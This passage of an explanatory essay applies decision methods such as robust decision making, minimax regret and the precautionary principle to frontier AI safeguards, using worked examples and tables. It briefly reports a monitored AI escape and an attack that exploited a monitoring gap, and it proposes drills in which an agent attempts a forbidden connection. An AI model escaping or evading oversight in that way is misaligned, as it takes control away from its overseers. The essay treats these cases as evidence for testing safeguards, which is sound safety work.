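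Robust decision making is one such method. Its purpose, according to *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), is to produce better decisions rather than better predictions. It grew out of a dispute at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that had built detailed computer models of war. When a British fleet set off for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the conflict would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, and the sceptics reasonably wondered what that insight was worth. Robust decision making uses imperfect models for the more modest purpose of finding the conditions under which a plan fails.

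Planners test a proposed plan against many possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the one they think most likely.

Take the warning-level formula as a small example. A developer plans to start building a safeguard at one eighth of *T* and tests every two months. It doesn't know whether capability will double every 2, 4 or 8 months, whether the safeguard will take 3, 6 or 9 months to build, or whether elicitation will multiply capability by 1, 2 or 4. The safeguard is ready in time in 14 of the 27 possible combinations. The plan fails in eight of the nine combinations where capability doubles every two months, but in only one of the nine where it doubles every eight months.

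The developer could start work at 1/32 of *T*, which succeeds in 23 of the 27 futures but means spending money much earlier. Or it could keep the original plan but, if the doubling time drops below four months, hold back new models until the safeguard is ready. The doubling time is then a signpost, a measure planners watch to see when the plan has stopped working. A real analysis would use hundreds or thousands of futures and measure costs as well as safety.

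Planners also look for assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring plan depended on the assumption that a research model was too weak to need watching. If anyone had written this assumption down, they could have asked what would happen if it was wrong and what monitoring the model anyway would require.

Minimax regret is a simpler rule for choosing without probabilities: choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the cost of the chosen option minus the cost of the option that would have been best, given how things turned out. Here is an example with invented costs, in millions of dollars, for a developer that doesn't know whether its new model has a dangerous capability.

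| Choice | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 0 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Release in stages | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Hold back for six months | 150 | 150 | 150 |

If the model is dangerous, the best choice is to hold it back, which costs 150. Releasing it to everyone would cost 850 more, which is the figure in the last column. Staged release has the smallest maximum regret. A planner who considered only the worst cost of each option would hold the model back instead, because holding back costs at most 150 and staged release could cost 200.

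Staged release also has the lowest average cost if the chance of danger is anywhere between about 6 and 67 per cent, so somebody who puts the chance at 10 per cent can agree on what to do with somebody who puts it at 60. Much of the appeal of methods for deep uncertainty is that people who will never agree on a forecast may still agree on a decision.

The answer depends heavily on the figures in the table. If even a staged release of a dangerous model could do irreversible harm worth 5,000, the rule would favour holding it back. Minimax regret also can't account for outcomes missing from the table, so it suits known dangers with unknown probabilities better than dangers nobody has identified.

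The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, this would support monitoring and staged release before anyone had proved that a model was dangerous. Stronger versions allow a new activity only once whoever proposes it has shown that it is safe.

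The strong version has a problem because holding back can also cause serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software could help a hospital fix its systems before an intruder breaks in, and nobody can prove that withholding the model is safe. Xavier, whose position is closer to the Rio version, argues that governments shouldn't wait for definitive proof, but that speculation alone doesn't justify broad restrictions that treat every risk alike.

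### What precaution costs

A developer guarding against dangers it cannot name can always add another filter, another month of testing or another reviewer, and nobody can show that it has done enough. Established industries also have to decide when their safeguards are sufficient. In the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the usual rule is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. But this approach needs an estimate of the risk, and there isn't one for a danger that nobody has thought of.

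A developer can still set a limit on spending by judging general safeguards on the known dangers they reduce. If monitoring costs $10 million a year and prevents $12 million of ordinary fraud, it is worth having even if it never catches anything unexpected. Some safeguards may be worth having only because they protect against a rare catastrophe. This method can't justify those, so the developer has to choose a budget for them and admit that the figure is a judgement.

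Restrictions also need a rule for when they end, or they will either stay indefinitely or be dropped as soon as they become inconvenient. A developer could decide in advance to widen access after 100,000 conversations without a serious incident. By the rule of three (3/*n*), that would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of serious incidents was below about 3 in 100,000 conversations, at least among users like those in the trial. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how serious the harm would be.

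Delay often harms people other than those it protects. Patients may wait longer for a useful diagnostic tool because a different customer might misuse the same model. Staged release reduces this harm by giving some people the benefits early, and developers can include defenders among the first. A warning level need not delay anything. At one eighth of *T*, the developer starts building a safeguard and can keep releasing models. It has to stop only if the safeguard isn't ready when a model gets close to being dangerous.

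Mengesha notes that false alarms also erode a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unseen. A company that delayed three harmless models would have trouble persuading its staff to delay a fourth. This is a good reason to keep the first response to a warning limited, such as more tests and closer monitoring, and to save long delays for stronger evidence.

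Competition is probably the greatest threat to safety margins. A company that keeps a large margin bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so each company has a reason to leave caution to others. AI companies also don't know how much caution is enough, and this uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money together to prevent a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

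A margin can also disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. Some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds beyond that of competitors' existing models. If each release is 10 per cent riskier than the last, every one may look acceptable, but ten such releases multiply the risk by 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Measuring every model against the same baseline would prevent it, but the industry hasn't agreed on one.

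The usual reply is that a regulator should set the same minimum margin for everyone, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. This works only within the regulator's jurisdiction, so a foreign competitor may ignore it. Mengesha proposes a less ambitious measure, a registry of plans. It can't guarantee cooperation, but companies that know how the others intend to respond should coordinate better than they do now, because a company that expects its rivals to stop at a certain warning has less reason to fear stopping too.

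### How much evidence is there that these measures work?

There is very little evidence that most of these measures work, largely because they are so new. Ziosi and colleagues list the effectiveness of safeguards as an open problem on which experts have not reached a consensus. They also say that whether robust decision making suits frontier AI is largely untested, so its record in climate and disaster planning is only a reason to try it.

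There is also no accepted way to add up different risks. A model might have a slightly raised risk of helping hackers, a small risk of helping poisoners and a moderate risk of misleading patients, each below its own limit. Under their frameworks, developers mostly assess these risks one at a time, and they rarely explain how they decide whether the total is acceptable. Safety cases also can't rule out unknown risks, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on safety cases may create a false sense of safety, particularly about unpredictable failures with severe effects.

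The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's replay of the July attack and from the escape its monitoring caught in September. This evidence is encouraging, but it consists of one reconstruction and one real case, both reported by the company whose safeguards were in question.

Organisations could gather better evidence without waiting for accidents by staging harmless incidents that the staff on duty don't know about. For example, they could instruct an agent to attempt a forbidden connection and record how long it takes someone to notice and stop it. A system that misses about one incident in seven could still pass twenty drills in a row. Planners would learn much more about which safeguards to trust from a few hundred drills, spread over many kinds of incident and shared between companies.
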